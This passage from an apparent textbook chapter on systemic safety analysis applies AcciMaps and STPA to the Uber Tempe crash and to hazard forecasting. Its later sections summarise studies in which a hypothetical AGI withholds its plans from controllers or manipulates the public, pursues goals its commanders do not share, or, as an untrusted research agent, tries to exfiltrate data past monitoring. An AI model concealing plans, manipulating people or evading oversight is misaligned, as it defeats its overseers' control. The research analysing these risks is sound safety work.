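| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane | The software planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle, fully in the car's path | The software detected an emergency and held back braking for one second |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle, fully in the car's path | An alert sounded, and the software planned a gradual slowdown |
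| 0.02 | 39.0 | – | The operator took the wheel |

The sensors detected Herzberg in plenty of time, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was moving steadily across the road. It also treated unknown objects as stationary and predicted that a bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along the lane. Uber had not designed the software to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

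Uber had also restricted emergency braking, because false alarms could make the car brake violently for no reason. When the software detected an emergency, it waited one second before acting, without alerting the operator, so that it could check the hazard or the operator could take over. After the wait, it would brake hard only if it could avoid the collision completely while decelerating at no more than 7 metres per second squared and increasing the deceleration at no more than 5 metres per second cubed. At that rate the brakes would have needed 1.4 seconds to reach the permitted maximum, and only 1.2 seconds remained before impact when the software detected the emergency. Even if it had started braking immediately, it would have slowed the car only to about 35 mph. The wait therefore mattered less than the late recognition and the limits on braking.

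The Volvo had its own emergency braking system, which could detect pedestrians, but it switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Both companies considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated how its system would have responded to 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had assumed perfect sensors and had an interest in the result. But a British research centre, Thatcham Research, tested a standard car of the same model on a track with a dummy pushing a bicycle, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed down significantly before hitting it.

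The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and start to respond in time to prevent the crash. The road had working street lights, and nothing blocked the view.

For a cause-consequence chart, an analyst could choose as the critical event the moment when the car and Herzberg came onto a collision course. The chart then branches at each remaining protection:

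- Did Uber's software slow the car early?
- Did the operator brake?
- Did Volvo's system brake?
- Did Uber's software brake hard at the end?

The answer was no each time. If the analyst chose the impact itself as the event, all four protections would be listed among the causes, and the branches after the event would mostly cover medical help.

### Placing the decisions at their levels

Stanton, Salmon and colleagues drew an AcciMap of the crash in *Models and Methods for Collision Analysis* (2019), as part of a comparison of eight methods. They used eight levels, adding national committees and international influences above government. Their ActorMap has 19 actors, and their AcciMap shows 39 decisions, actions and events. They had to rely on the NTSB's short preliminary report and news coverage. The table below uses their levels, with the top two combined, but takes most of its facts from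 the final NTSB report.

| Level | Decision or condition | What a different decision could have done |
|---|---|---|
| International and national standards | No binding standard covered road tests of automated cars | Required two people in each car |
| Federal and state government | Arizona let companies test with an operator on board without applying for permission | Made Uber explain how it kept operators attentive |
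| Regulators | The federal road safety agency, NHTSA, asked for safety reports but did not require or evaluate them | Exposed the lack of a safety plan before testing |
| Company management and local government | Uber had no safety department, and its head of operations doubled as safety manager | Given somebody the job of assessing all the protections together |
| | Tempe had laid decorative brick on the median that looked like a path | Discouraged people from crossing there |
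| Technical and operational management | Uber cut the crew from two operators to one | Made it harder to watch a show unnoticed |
| | Engineers switched off Volvo's braking and restricted their own | Prevented the impact or reduced its speed |
| | Supervisors rarely checked the camera that filmed operators | Revealed the use of phones |
| Driving | The operator watched her phone | Left time to brake |
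| | Herzberg crossed in front of an approaching car | Avoided the collision course |
| Equipment and surroundings | The operator had her phone within reach | Removed the distraction |

The clearest rule violations are near the bottom of the table. The operator ignored Uber's ban on phones, and Herzberg broke Arizona's law on where pedestrians may cross. Uber broke no federal standard by switching off Volvo's emergency braking, because the standards did not require cars to have it. Arizona also allowed Uber to test with one operator. A map of violations alone would therefore have shown the operator and Herzberg but few of Uber's decisions.

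Some broken rules do not belong on the map. Uber's policy required drug tests before employment, at random and after a crash, but the company never tested this operator. The NTSB took this as a sign of a poor safety culture but found no evidence that drugs had impaired the operator, so a test would probably not have changed the outcome.

The change from two operators to one shows how to apply the inclusion rule when the effect is less certain. Uber made the change in September and October 2017, after installing a tablet that simplified note-taking, and told investigators that the change let it run more test cars. Uber could have kept two operators. Fortune (2019) reported that Cruise, a competitor owned by General Motors, used two. But the second person in Uber's cars had sat in the passenger seat recording what the software did on a laptop, and might also have been looking down. The stronger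 argument for including the change is that few people would watch television at work for 40 minutes with a colleague beside them.

The map is most useful for showing how the decisions depended on each other. Engineers could restrict automatic braking because they expected the operator to step in. Operations managers then removed the second operator, and supervisors seldom checked on the one who remained. As at Zeebrugge, each group left the others with less protection than they expected.

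Stanton and colleagues acknowledge that the map cannot show gradual change. Adding dates partly makes up for this. For example, the second operator had been gone for about five months when the crash happened. That dates one loss of protection, but it would take a longer series of changes to show that Uber had been migrating toward the boundary.

### From the AcciMap to the flow of information

A generic AcciMap requires more than one crash, so an analyst would need other cases in which a person was supposed to supervise an automated car. The NTSB had already investigated two such crashes, in Williston, Florida, in 2016 and in Culver City, California, in January 2018. In both, it found that the driver had been inattentive and had relied too much on the automation.

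Before the Tempe crash, Uber had recorded 37 crashes and other incidents involving test cars that were driving themselves. In 33 of them, another vehicle had hit the test car, usually from behind. An analyst who chose cases from these records by how often they occurred would have studied rear-end collisions and probably overlooked pedestrians.

Stanton and colleagues did not draw an InfoMap, but the NTSB's findings describe several of the information flows it would show. One should have run from the cars to the supervisors. A camera filmed each operator, but supervisors usually watched the recordings only after someone reported a problem. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 Uber identified 18 operators who had broken the phone rule, and it retrained nine and dismissed nine. The operator in the Tempe crash had driven the same route 73 times in autonomous mode, and the NTSB found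 no sign that anyone had reviewed her recordings. On the night of the crash, she was looking down for about a third of the time the car was moving.

A second flow of information should have linked the training staff to the software engineers. Operators often met pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks, and their training included motorised dummies that did the same. People at Uber therefore knew about the hazard, but the software was not designed to account for it. The NTSB does not explain whether the engineers were unaware of the problem or had decided to deal with it later. An interviewer would need to find out, because a lack of awareness calls for better communication, while a postponed fix calls for a limit on where the cars may drive until it is made.

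Very little information reached the government, and Arizona did not ask for any. NHTSA invited companies to submit safety reports. Only 16 had done so by late 2019, although 62 held permits to test in California alone. Uber submitted its report in November 2018, eight months after the crash.

### What the analysts recommended

Stanton and colleagues drew 21 recommendations from their map, with at least one at every level. They called for new standards and laws for road tests, and for compulsory permits. They recommended that Uber study the operator's task and workload, use two drivers who regularly swap roles, fit dual controls, and leave the car's built-in safety systems switched on. They also recommended that the city fence off places where people are tempted to cross, and that drivers put their phones in the glovebox before setting off.

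Uber adopted several of these measures when it resumed testing in December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. It put two people in each car. It also kept Volvo's emergency braking on, after changing the frequency of its own radars and agreeing with Volvo which system would take priority. The two systems could therefore work together, at least after these changes. Uber also removed the one-second wait, set up a separate safety department, and installed a camera system that sounds a chime when the driver looks away for several seconds. In the company's own simulation of the crash, the new software started braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact.

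Changes outside the company were more limited. Tempe replaced the brick path with rocks that are hard to walk on. Arizona suspended Uber's testing, but by November 2019 it had not changed the rules, so another company could still test the way Uber had.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's weak risk assessment and supervision as contributing factors. But none of its six recommendations is about the operator. Two are for NHTSA, two for Arizona, one for the association of state motor vehicle administrators, and one for Uber. The investigators looked for improvements at the upper levels, as Rasmussen and Svedung would have done.

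### Common faults

A map that stops at the driver leads to remedies that deal only with the driver. Uber had already tried such remedies, dismissing and retraining drivers who used their phones. The replacements had the same dull task and were just as unlikely to be caught using a phone.

The opposite fault is to list everything. In Tempe, one street light near the scene was out, the bicycle had no side reflectors, and Uber had no proper policy on fatigue. But the NTSB found that the other lights were bright enough and saw no evidence of fatigue. To keep a map manageable, the analyst can write beside each box what somebody could have decided differently and what effect this would have had, and delete the box if there is no plausible answer. The table above does this in its last column. Even then, a map doesn't show how much each decision mattered. The missing international standard takes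 up as much space as the television show, although its effect on the crash is much less certain.

Links drawn without good evidence can lead to the wrong remedy. Stanton and colleagues wrote that the road had no lighting, and recommended better lighting. The final NTSB report describes six street lights near the scene, five of them working. In a test under the same lighting, a police officer driving the car could see a stand-in pedestrian from 637 feet (194 metres) away. Stanton and colleagues also wrote that Uber's engineers had disabled Volvo's braking to avoid an erratic ride. According to the NTSB, the engineers disabled it because it conflicted with Uber's own system, and Uber restricted its own braking because of the worry about false alarms. An engineer who accepted the ride-comfort explanation would tolerate a rougher ride, but the two systems' radars would still interfere with each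 other.

Stanton and colleagues could not have known what the final report would contain, but the example shows why each link needs a source. Rasmussen and Svedung number the boxes on their maps and tie each number to a note based on the accident report, so an analyst can see which links to redraw when new evidence appears.

Using the map to assign blame makes it harder to complete. Rasmussen and Svedung show their maps to the decision-makers as "conversation pieces" during interviews. A manager who sees "negligently removed the second operator" is likely to call a lawyer. If the box reads "one operator per car from October 2017", the same manager may explain who wanted more cars on the road and why. A person's place on the map shows only that they could have changed the outcome, which is also true of the city workers who laid the brick path. Courts and employers can still decide who was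 at fault, but they need other evidence, such as what each person knew and was obliged to do.

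## Forecasting hazards when there is no accident record

An AcciMap starts from an accident, but a new autonomous system has had few or none. A short record can also be misleading, as Uber's was before the Tempe crash. Researchers in Rasmussen's tradition have therefore developed methods that start from a description of how the system is supposed to work. The analyst assumes that one element in the description fails and works out the consequences. That element is a task in Net-HARMS, a flow of information in EAST Broken Links, and a purpose, function or piece of equipment in Work Domain Analysis Broken Nodes. In Nancy Leveson's STPA, a related method, the analyst examines control loops.

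### Net-HARMS

Dallat, Salmon and Goode published the Networked Hazard Analysis and Risk Management System, or Net-HARMS, in 2018. In a separate review, *Risky systems versus risky people*, they found that most existing methods overlook risks that arise among supervisors, managers, regulators and governments. Net-HARMS covers those levels too. An analysis has six steps:

1. Break the whole activity down into tasks, including the work of designers and managers as well as front-line staff.
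2. Draw the tasks as a network, with a link wherever one task affects another.
3. Go through a list of risk modes, which are standard ways for a task to go wrong, and note which of them could plausibly affect each task.
4. Rate each risk low, medium or high for probability and for seriousness. This step is optional.
5. Follow each risk along the links from its task, and ask what it would do to the next task. The answers are the emergent risks.
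6. Choose controls for the task risks, and separate controls for the emergent risks.

Dallat and colleagues adapted the risk modes from SHERPA, a 1986 method for predicting human error. *State of science* (Read, Shorrock and colleagues, 2021) lists errors in acting, checking and communicating among SHERPA's modes. Analysts normally apply SHERPA to individual operators, so Dallat and colleagues changed the modes to suit organisations and equipment as well.

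### A delivery robot that asks for help

In this invented example, a company runs small robots that carry parcels along pavements. When a robot reaches a road it cannot cross alone, it stops and hands control to a remote operator. The analyst looks at three tasks: a manager plans the shift, the robot asks for help, and the operator steers it across. The first two tasks affect the third, so the network has two links. The table shows two risk modes applied to each task.

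| Task | Done badly | Information does not get through |
|---|---|---|
| Plan the shift (manager) | Each operator covers too many robots at the busiest hour | Operators do not learn that a colleague is absent |
| Ask for help (robot) | The robot stops too late, with its front wheels in the road | The robot does not report that one of its cameras is dirty |
| Steer across the road (operator) | The operator misjudges the speed of a car | The operator does not tell the robot that it has control again |

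Most of these risks have a fairly obvious control. For example, the company can limit the number of robots per operator.

The analyst finds an emergent risk by following the link from the overloaded shift to the operator's task. An operator with several robots waiting may start one across the road, then switch to an urgent request from another, leaving the first stopped in traffic. This risk is not in the table because it arises only when the two tasks combine. Limiting the number of robots makes it rarer, but two robots can still need help at the same moment, so the risk needs its own control, such as software that stops an operator from opening a second request until the first robot has reached the far kerb.

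That control makes the other robots wait, so some parcels arrive late and managers have a reason to switch it off. Net-HARMS has no step for this kind of pressure. An analyst who accepts Rasmussen's account of migration would record that pressure next to the control.

### A test against real incidents

Dallat and colleagues used Net-HARMS to forecast risks in a five-day outdoor education programme and compared the forecasts with 351 incident reports from that field. The safety practitioner Hutchinson summarises the results in *Identifying risks and emergent risks across sociotechnical systems*. The analysts had forecast all but four of the 119 contributory factors in the reports, along with 1,476 risks that did not appear in them.

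The analysis produced 1,363 emergent risks, 5.8 times the number of task risks. Of these, 1,131 came from designing, planning and reviewing the programme, and 232 from running it. Dallat and colleagues concluded that most of the potential for risk arises before the activity begins. They may be right, but the count partly reflects how the method works. The analyst considers each task's risks once for every link leaving that task, so a stage divided into many connected tasks will produce many emergent risks even if it is not especially dangerous.

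The small number of misses is also less impressive than it looks, because a list of almost 1,600 risks is likely to include most of the things that go wrong. Dallat and colleagues reply that an unmatched forecast may be a risk that has not hurt anybody yet. They add that the reports contained little about managers and regulators, partly because the staff who wrote them were not used to considering those levels. Both points are plausible, but if every unmatched forecast may still come true, unmatched forecasts cannot count as evidence against the method, however many there are.

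### EAST Broken Links

An analyst using Event Analysis of Systemic Teamwork (EAST) draws three networks. The task network shows the activities and how they depend on each other. The social network shows the agents, which can be people, organisations or machines, and who communicates with whom. The information network shows what the agents need to know. The analyst then combines the networks to see which pieces of information each link carries.

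In *Beyond human error taxonomies in assessment of risk in sociotechnical systems* (2017), Stanton and Harvey turned EAST into a forecasting method by breaking links in its networks. They start from the view that most accidents happen at least partly because information did not get through. In the Kegworth air crash of 1989, for example, the pilots shut down the wrong engine because they had no clear indication from the aircraft of which one was on fire. The analyst removes one link at a time from the task and social networks, and asks what would happen if each piece of information on that link failed to arrive. The analyst does not break links in the information network, because information goes missing only when an agent or a task fails to pass it on.

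Stanton and Harvey studied a Royal Navy exercise in which Hawk jets fly low over the sea to imitate missiles, so that ships' crews can practise their defence. The Hawk has no radar altimeter, which makes it hard to fly accurately at such heights, and one struck the sea in 2000. The Navy then raised the minimum height, and raised it again when less experienced pilots joined. With the help of an officer who knew the operation, Stanton and Harvey mapped seven agents connected by 19 links and ten tasks connected by 12. They identified 137 risks by breaking these 31 links.

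The most useful result was that the Navy's minimum height for the jets had moved some of the risk from the pilots to the sailors. Flying higher protects the pilots, but the jet then imitates a sea-skimming missile poorly, so the ship's crew is less ready for a real one. Somebody who assessed only the flights would have seen the pilots' safety improve and missed the added risk to the crew.

Many of the other entries record little more than a broken link. For example, if pilots do not tell the responsible senior officer about near misses, the listed risk is that the officer does not hear about them, and the remedy is that pilots must report them. It would be more helpful to know why pilots do not report them. Stanton and Harvey's expert gave a partial explanation, that pilots had different ideas of what counts as a near miss.

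### Work Domain Analysis Broken Nodes

Work Domain Analysis describes what a system is for and what it has to work with, but not who does what or in which order. It uses a diagram that Rasmussen devised, the abstraction hierarchy, which usually has five levels. For the delivery robot, a small part of it might look like this:

| Level | Example |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Deliver parcels without hurting anyone |
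| Measures of success | Injuries, delivery times |
| Functions | Crossing roads |
| Processes | Detecting approaching cars |
| Equipment | Cameras |

Each item is a node, linked to the nodes above and below it. The links up from a node show why the system needs it, and the links down show how the system achieves it. To forecast risks, the analyst supposes that a node fails and follows the effects through the hierarchy. If a camera breaks, the robot may not detect a car, which makes crossing unsafe and leads to injuries.

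An analyst can also break a node near the top while all the equipment works. Suppose the company stops counting injuries and near misses and measures only delivery times. Engineers may then tune the robot to accept smaller gaps in traffic, which makes it more dangerous even though no component has failed. The method is attractive for studying AI because people worry about capable systems pursuing the wrong goal as well as about faulty parts.

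### An AI in charge of a state's roads

McLean, King and colleagues (2023), in *Forecasting emergent risks in advanced AI systems*, applied EAST Broken Links to an artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do a broad range of mental tasks at least as well as people. In their scenario, set around 2050, an Australian state government puts an AGI called MILTON in charge of road transport. MILTON controls road signs, surveillance systems and automated cars, which share the roads with human drivers. Its goals are safety, efficiency, a clean environment and a healthy economy, and a team of human specialists monitors it.

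The eight researchers designed this world in three online workshops. Six of them then spent two days drawing the networks, and the other two reviewed the result. The networks contained five broad tasks, 33 agents and 41 pieces of information. One analyst broke the links, a second checked the work, and the rest reviewed it.

They found 363 risks, 141 from the task network and 222 from the social network. The table shows the main kinds, and one risk can count under several.

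| Kind of risk | Task network | Social network | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 65 | 118 | Car makers do not receive crash data, so they do not make cars safer |
| Efficiency | 51 | 81 | Automated cars do not report the state of the traffic, so MILTON plans poor routes |
| Public relations | 38 | 35 | The public cannot see what the system costs, and stops trusting it |
| Environment | 7 | 14 | The government does not learn how much the roads pollute |
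| Economy | 6 | 12 | Freight companies budget without knowing what their journeys cost |
| Loss of human control | 11 | 10 | MILTON's controllers do not know what it is planning |

Most of these are ordinary problems that a human traffic authority could also have, but the entries on loss of control raise the possibility that MILTON might withhold information on purpose. McLean and colleagues mention this possibility, but a broken link looks the same on the diagram whether the cause is a software fault or concealment. A backup channel would help if the first one had failed, but not if MILTON was withholding its plans from both.

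They also noticed that MILTON would have no direct contact with pedestrians and cyclists and would have to reach them through apps and social media. They worry that it could use these to manipulate people, for instance by campaigning to get human drivers off the roads. The network diagram helped them see this risk, but breaking links did not, because manipulation works only if the message gets through.

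McLean and colleagues analysed only MILTON's own links in the social network. Their published measures imply that these were about 31 of the 546 links, so they left out more than 90%, such as those between the police and drivers. They acknowledge the omission, but it is serious by Rasmussen's standards, because much of the danger at Zeebrugge and in Tempe came from how several groups' decisions combined.

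### An uncrewed combat aircraft

The same eight researchers also studied an imagined uncrewed combat aircraft under the control of an AGI. They used Work Domain Analysis Broken Nodes in a conference paper, Salmon, McLean and colleagues (2022), in *It's risk, Jim, but not as we know it*. For a fuller study, Salmon, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *When tomorrow comes*, they added EAST Broken Links. They sorted the risks into five categories, which the list explains with invented examples:

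- **Sub-optimal performance:** the aircraft does its job badly, perhaps by misidentifying a target.
- **Goal alignment:** it pursues a goal that its commanders do not share, such as destroying targets after they want the fighting to stop.
- **Superintelligence:** it becomes so much more capable than its supervisors that they cannot judge its plans.
- **Over-control:** people restrict it so tightly that it cannot react to an attack in time.
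- **Enfeeblement:** people rely on it for so long that they lose the skills to manage without it.

Salmon and colleagues concluded that existing procedures for designing defence equipment can deal with most performance risks. They wrote that conventional safety management has never had to deal with goal alignment or superintelligence. For risks that existing procedures do not cover, they want controls on the developers, inside the AGI, and in the wider system of organisations and rules around it.

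The categories can conflict, much as the pilots' safety conflicted with the sailors' training. A commander who fears that the aircraft has the wrong goals may require human approval for every manoeuvre, which makes over-control more likely. A team that chooses controls for each category separately could miss this conflict.

### Which method to use at which stage

In *A framework of human factors methods*, Salmon, King and colleagues (2024) match human-factors methods to each phase of defence projects for AI systems, from deciding what the armed forces need to designing equipment and operating it. They developed the framework from a review of methods and a series of workshops. They urge developers to start early, and say teams need better ways to consider ethical principles while still deciding what capability to acquire.

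The forecasting methods need different amounts of detail, which suggests an order for using them. A team can break nodes as soon as it knows the system's purposes and functions, before deciding which jobs to give to people. It can use Net-HARMS once it has a list of tasks, and EAST Broken Links once it knows who will communicate with whom. The robot company could discover very early that it is dangerous to measure success by delivery times alone. It could foresee an operator abandoning a robot in the road only after somebody had proposed that one operator cover several robots.

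### Did the analysts forecast the hazards or assume them?

The 21 risks of losing control over MILTON show where in a road system this might happen and which information the controllers would need to notice it. They are not independent evidence that loss of control is likely, because McLean and colleagues built their networks partly from earlier writing on AGI. That writing included their own review of AGI's risks, which had already listed an AGI escaping human control and an AGI with unsafe goals.

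McLean and colleagues can fairly answer that describing one system in detail revealed risks that the general literature had missed. Their main example is public relations. If MILTON explains itself badly, people may reject it, and the government may have to remove it even if it has made the roads safer.

They accept that nobody outside the team checked the networks or the risks. They cite in their defence their long experience with road safety and with EAST, which some of them had developed. They also argue that no outside experts exist, because nobody is building an AGI to manage roads. That argument is less convincing, because a police officer or a traffic-control manager could have checked the parts of the network that describe their own work without knowing anything about AGI.

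Analysts can break only the links they thought to include in the network. McLean and colleagues left out the risks of connecting MILTON to the internet and recommended a separate study of cybersecurity. If the AI communicated in a way its designers had not planned, the network would have no link for it.

Other researchers involve more people so that they depend less on the analysts' imagination. Dallat found in her doctoral thesis on Net-HARMS, *More than People, Equipment and Environment*, that using several analysts was central to identifying the largest number of credible risks. *Human-centred risk assessment for a land-based control interface for an autonomous vessel* describes a way to involve future users. Participants act as the onshore operator and work through incidents using only the information on the control screen. This can expose a confusing display or an unclear division of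 responsibility before the ship sails. The robot company could do the same with its operators, then correct its task network after a few weeks of trials.

Scenarios are also useful where several AI systems interact. In *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025) used scenarios about an electricity grid and social welfare to look for risks that arise between AI agents. They also drew on examples from existing literature and sorted the risks into types. The scenarios help identify what might go wrong but, as in the MILTON study, they cannot show how often it would happen.

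### Choosing which risks to deal with first

Dallat and colleagues forecast so many risks for a five-day outdoor programme that one person, spending ten minutes on each, would need almost seven weeks to consider them all. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) states that listing every harm an AI system could cause is impossible. It proposes looking for bottlenecks, meaning the abilities, knowledge or access that could decide whether a harm is possible. For example, if a delivery robot physically cannot leave the kerb without an operator's permission, the company can concentrate on how operators give permission.

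Net-HARMS ratings offer another way to rank risks, but a new system provides little basis for rating probability. Engineers have techniques for estimating how often people make mistakes. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023), a review of methods from other industries, recommends them mainly for routine tasks with existing data on human reliability. Nobody has such data for a job that does not exist yet, so a probability rating of "low" or "high" is only the analyst's opinion.

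EAST's numbers measure how well connected an agent is, not how much harm it could do. In the MILTON study, the best-connected agents were personal apps, the police and social media. Neither MILTON nor its human controllers reached the threshold for a key agent on any of the four measures. A team that worked through the key agents first would have delayed examining the links on which human control depends.

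Ranking controls is often quicker than ranking risks, because one control can address many risks. In the Hawk study, five of the risks had the same underlying problem: a new risk assessment might not lead anyone to reconsider the minimum height. A rule requiring a review of the minimum height after every new assessment would address all five.

For the remaining risks, the analyst can ask what else would prevent an injury if the forecast came true. A dirty camera on the delivery robot may matter little if the operator can see the road through three others. If the operator abandons the robot in the middle of the road, only approaching drivers can prevent a collision, so that risk deserves attention sooner.

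## Analysing the control loops of an autonomous system with STPA

A forecast that starts by assuming a failure can miss accidents in which nothing fails. Leveson and Thomas (2018) describe one such accident in their *STPA Handbook*. The software of the Mars Polar Lander was supposed to shut down the descent engines as soon as sensors in the legs detected the ground. The sensors also normally gave false signals when the legs unfolded, but the software's requirements did not mention this. Every part worked as specified, and the engines shut down 40 metres above the surface.

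Nancy Leveson, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) with John Thomas to anticipate such accidents. For each decision that affects the hazard, the analyst works out when it would be dangerous and what could lead a person or a program to make it then.

### What Leveson took from Rasmussen and what she changed

In *Rasmussen's legacy* (2017), Leveson describes how she used Rasmussen's abstraction hierarchy to organise engineering specifications and his ideas about accidents to build her own accident model. She also used his account of human error as a mismatch between people and their tasks to bring human behaviour into hazard analysis. Engineers had usually left people out of it or assumed that they behaved at random.

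Leveson kept the levels of Rasmussen's 1997 model, from the legislature down to the machine, and his idea that organisations migrate toward higher risk. According to *Advancing a sociotechnical systems approach to workplace safety* (Carayon, Hancock and colleagues, 2015), which she co-wrote, she replaced the AcciMap's chain of events with control loops at every level. She also gave design as much space as operation, whereas Rasmussen had concentrated on how people run an existing system.

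Rasmussen had already argued for closed-loop control of safety before Leveson treated accidents as a problem of control rather than of failing components. Carayon and colleagues call Leveson's approach a critical change, which gives Rasmussen too little credit. Leveson's more distinctive contribution was a procedure for checking each control loop before anything goes wrong.

### The terms of the model

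Leveson introduced the System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes (STAMP) in the early 2000s, in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems*. STAMP treats safety as an emergent property: it depends on how the parts of a system interact, so engineers cannot find it by inspecting one part alone.

In STAMP, a controller is any person, organisation or program that makes decisions to keep something in a desired state. The commands it gives are called control actions, and the information it gets back is called feedback. A safety constraint is a limit on behaviour that the controllers must enforce. In air traffic control, for example, an instruction to climb is a control action, a radar position is feedback, and the minimum distance between aircraft is a safety constraint.

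A controller also needs a process model, which is its picture of the thing it controls. An air traffic controller's process model includes where each aircraft is and where it is heading. Accidents often happen because the process model is wrong, as when a worker steps onto a weak catwalk believing it is strong enough.

### The four steps, applied to emergency braking

In this invented example, a company tests automated cars on city streets at up to 20 metres per second (about 45 mph), with one operator in each car. The analysis follows Leveson and Thomas's analysis of an aircraft's automatic brakes.

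The analyst starts with the losses that people want to avoid, here death and injury, and then identifies hazards. A hazard is a state of the whole system that will lead to a loss if conditions outside the system are bad enough. Here, the hazard is that the car gets too close to a person, vehicle or object to avoid hitting it. Brake failure is only one possible cause of this hazard, and an analyst who started there might overlook the others. The hazard should not be defined as the car moving, because a car has to move to be useful.

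Next, the analyst draws the control structure. The table shows three of its controllers.

| Controller | Control actions | Feedback | What the process model must include |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations managers | Assign operators to shifts, choose routes | Incident reports, in-car video | Whether operators watch the road |
| Operator | Brakes or takes the wheel | View of the road, alerts | Whether the software has detected a danger |
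| Driving software | Brakes, steers | Cameras, radar, speed | Where people are and which way they are moving |

The third step is to find the unsafe control actions. Leveson and Thomas distinguish four kinds, and the analyst checks every control action for each. The table shows this check for the software's command to brake hard.

| Kind | When it is dangerous |
|---|---|
| Not given | A person is in the car's path, and the software does not brake |
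| Given | The road is clear, a truck is close behind, and the software brakes hard |
| Given too early, too late or in the wrong order | The software starts braking when the car is already too close to stop |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The software releases the brakes while the person is still in the way, or holds the car on a railway crossing |

The analyst may not remove an entry from the list just because some other protection exists. Under this rule, Uber's engineers would have kept the missing brake command on their list, even though they expected the operator to step in.

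In the last step, the analyst identifies loss scenarios, which explain how an unsafe control action could occur. The software might fail to brake for a person because its computer has lost power, because it is programmed to wait, or because its process model is wrong, as it was in Tempe. The analyst also considers what could stop a correct command from working, such as ice on the road or interference from a second braking system.

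The same steps apply to the managers. Assigning a shift to an operator who has stopped watching the road is unsafe. A manager might do so because nobody has reported a problem, but the lack of reports is weak evidence if nobody reviews the video.

The analyst can now turn the unsafe actions into constraints. The software needs a stopping distance. Suppose that the car can slow down by at most 7 metres per second squared, and that its braking builds up by 5 metres per second cubed, the limits that Uber used. The build-up then takes 1.4 seconds, during which the car travels 25.7 metres and slows from 20 to 15.1 metres per second. It needs another 15.1² / (2 × 7) = 16.3 metres to stop, which makes 42 metres in all. A one-second wait before braking would add 20 metres. With a few metres to spare, the constraints could read:

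- **For the software:** If the car is travelling at 20 metres per second on a dry road, and from 65 metres away has a clear view of a person-sized object in its path or moving into it, the software must start braking at least 45 metres before the object, whatever class it has assigned to the object.
- **For the company:** After an operator's first week, managers must not assign that operator a shift unless a supervisor has watched at least 30 minutes of the operator's in-car video, chosen at random, from the previous week.

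Engineers can test the software on a track with dummies that walk, stand still or push a bicycle. An auditor can test the company by comparing its shift records with its review records. The operator in the Tempe crash looked down so often that half an hour of similar video would very probably have revealed the problem.

The software constraint makes the car brake earlier, on less certain information, so it will brake unnecessarily more often, which the table also lists as unsafe. STPA has no rule for settling this conflict. Driving more slowly is one way to ease it. At 25 mph, the same calculation gives a stopping distance of 16 metres, so the software has more time to confirm a hazard before it must brake.

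### Studies of AI systems

In *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, Dobbe (2022) argues that to make an AI system safe, engineers have to analyse its users, the people it affects and the institutions around it, as well as work on the model. Dobbe lists four things a controller needs: a goal that includes the safety constraints, the power to affect the process, a way to observe it, and a model of how the process behaves.

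Dobbe applies this list to the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which authorities wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud, partly on the basis of an automated risk classification. Many families fell deep into debt, and some lost their homes. The classification had the power to affect families, but it relied on illegitimate information and had no safeguards, and nobody had modelled what a false accusation would do to a household. Dobbe thinks that such a model would have led to a constraint against unjustified accusations, with a proper way to appeal. This is plausible, and the case shows that the terms fit an administrative disaster. But Dobbe analysed the scandal with hindsight, so the case doesn't show that an analyst would have predicted it.

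Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, carried out STPA on three systems that they chose for their differences.

| System | Type of AI | Who decides | How the researchers learned about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early warning of sepsis in premature babies | Linear regression, a simple statistical formula | A clinician | A meeting with the developers, and a published paper |
| Automatic insulin doses for diabetes | Reinforcement learning, which improves by trial and error | The software | Monthly meetings with two researchers for eight months |
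| Images for planning a video | A generative model that turns text into pictures | An artist | Eight interviews, and a workshop with 15 participants |

STPA's main concepts and all four of its steps worked for each system, but the researchers had to adapt them where a model was opaque, acted on its own or produced complex output. They published these adaptations as a guideline called PHASE. They report that the analysis helped them find hazards that build up from several separate problems, consider social causes of harm, trace each harm to somebody who could reduce it, and watch for new hazards.

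The study is good evidence that people can use STPA on quite different kinds of AI. It is weaker evidence that STPA is better than other methods, because the researchers who adapted it also judged how useful it was. They also studied the sepsis formula in much less depth than the other two systems, which may partly explain why it seemed easier to analyse.

In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) examined the safety frameworks of companies that build the most capable AI models. These frameworks set thresholds for dangerous abilities and state which protections apply once a model reaches them. Mylius found that the frameworks mentioned workshops and expert discussions but no systematic way of finding hazards.

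Mylius analysed an AI agent that does research inside such a company and has access to its valuable code. Nobody knows whether the agent is trustworthy, so other software and human reviewers check its work. Mylius followed up one of the 18 listed hazards, that the agent sends sensitive data outside the company.

One of the control actions is to shut the agent down, which can be unsafe if the responsible team does it too late. In the loss scenario, the team detects an attempted theft while the company is racing to finish important research. The team convinces itself that closer monitoring will be enough, and it also lacks the authority to overrule the research managers. The theft succeeds, and the delay sets a precedent for putting business first. This is an example of Rasmussen's cost gradient influencing a single decision. An STPA analyst has to explain why a competent team would wait, which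 may reveal such pressure. The analyst still has to think of the pressure, since it does not follow from the four kinds of unsafe action.

Mylius suggests that companies use such scenarios to check their safety cases, the written arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In answer to the possible objection that the analysis takes too long, Mylius cites a trial at Google, in which two engineers working part-time for five months found defects that "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents" if Google had known of them earlier. That is encouraging, although Thomas, who helped develop STPA, co-wrote the report on the trial. Mylius worked from a published sketch of an AI company's safeguards rather than a real deployment, and recommends that companies start with a small trial on one threat.

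### Can anyone write a process model for a learned system?

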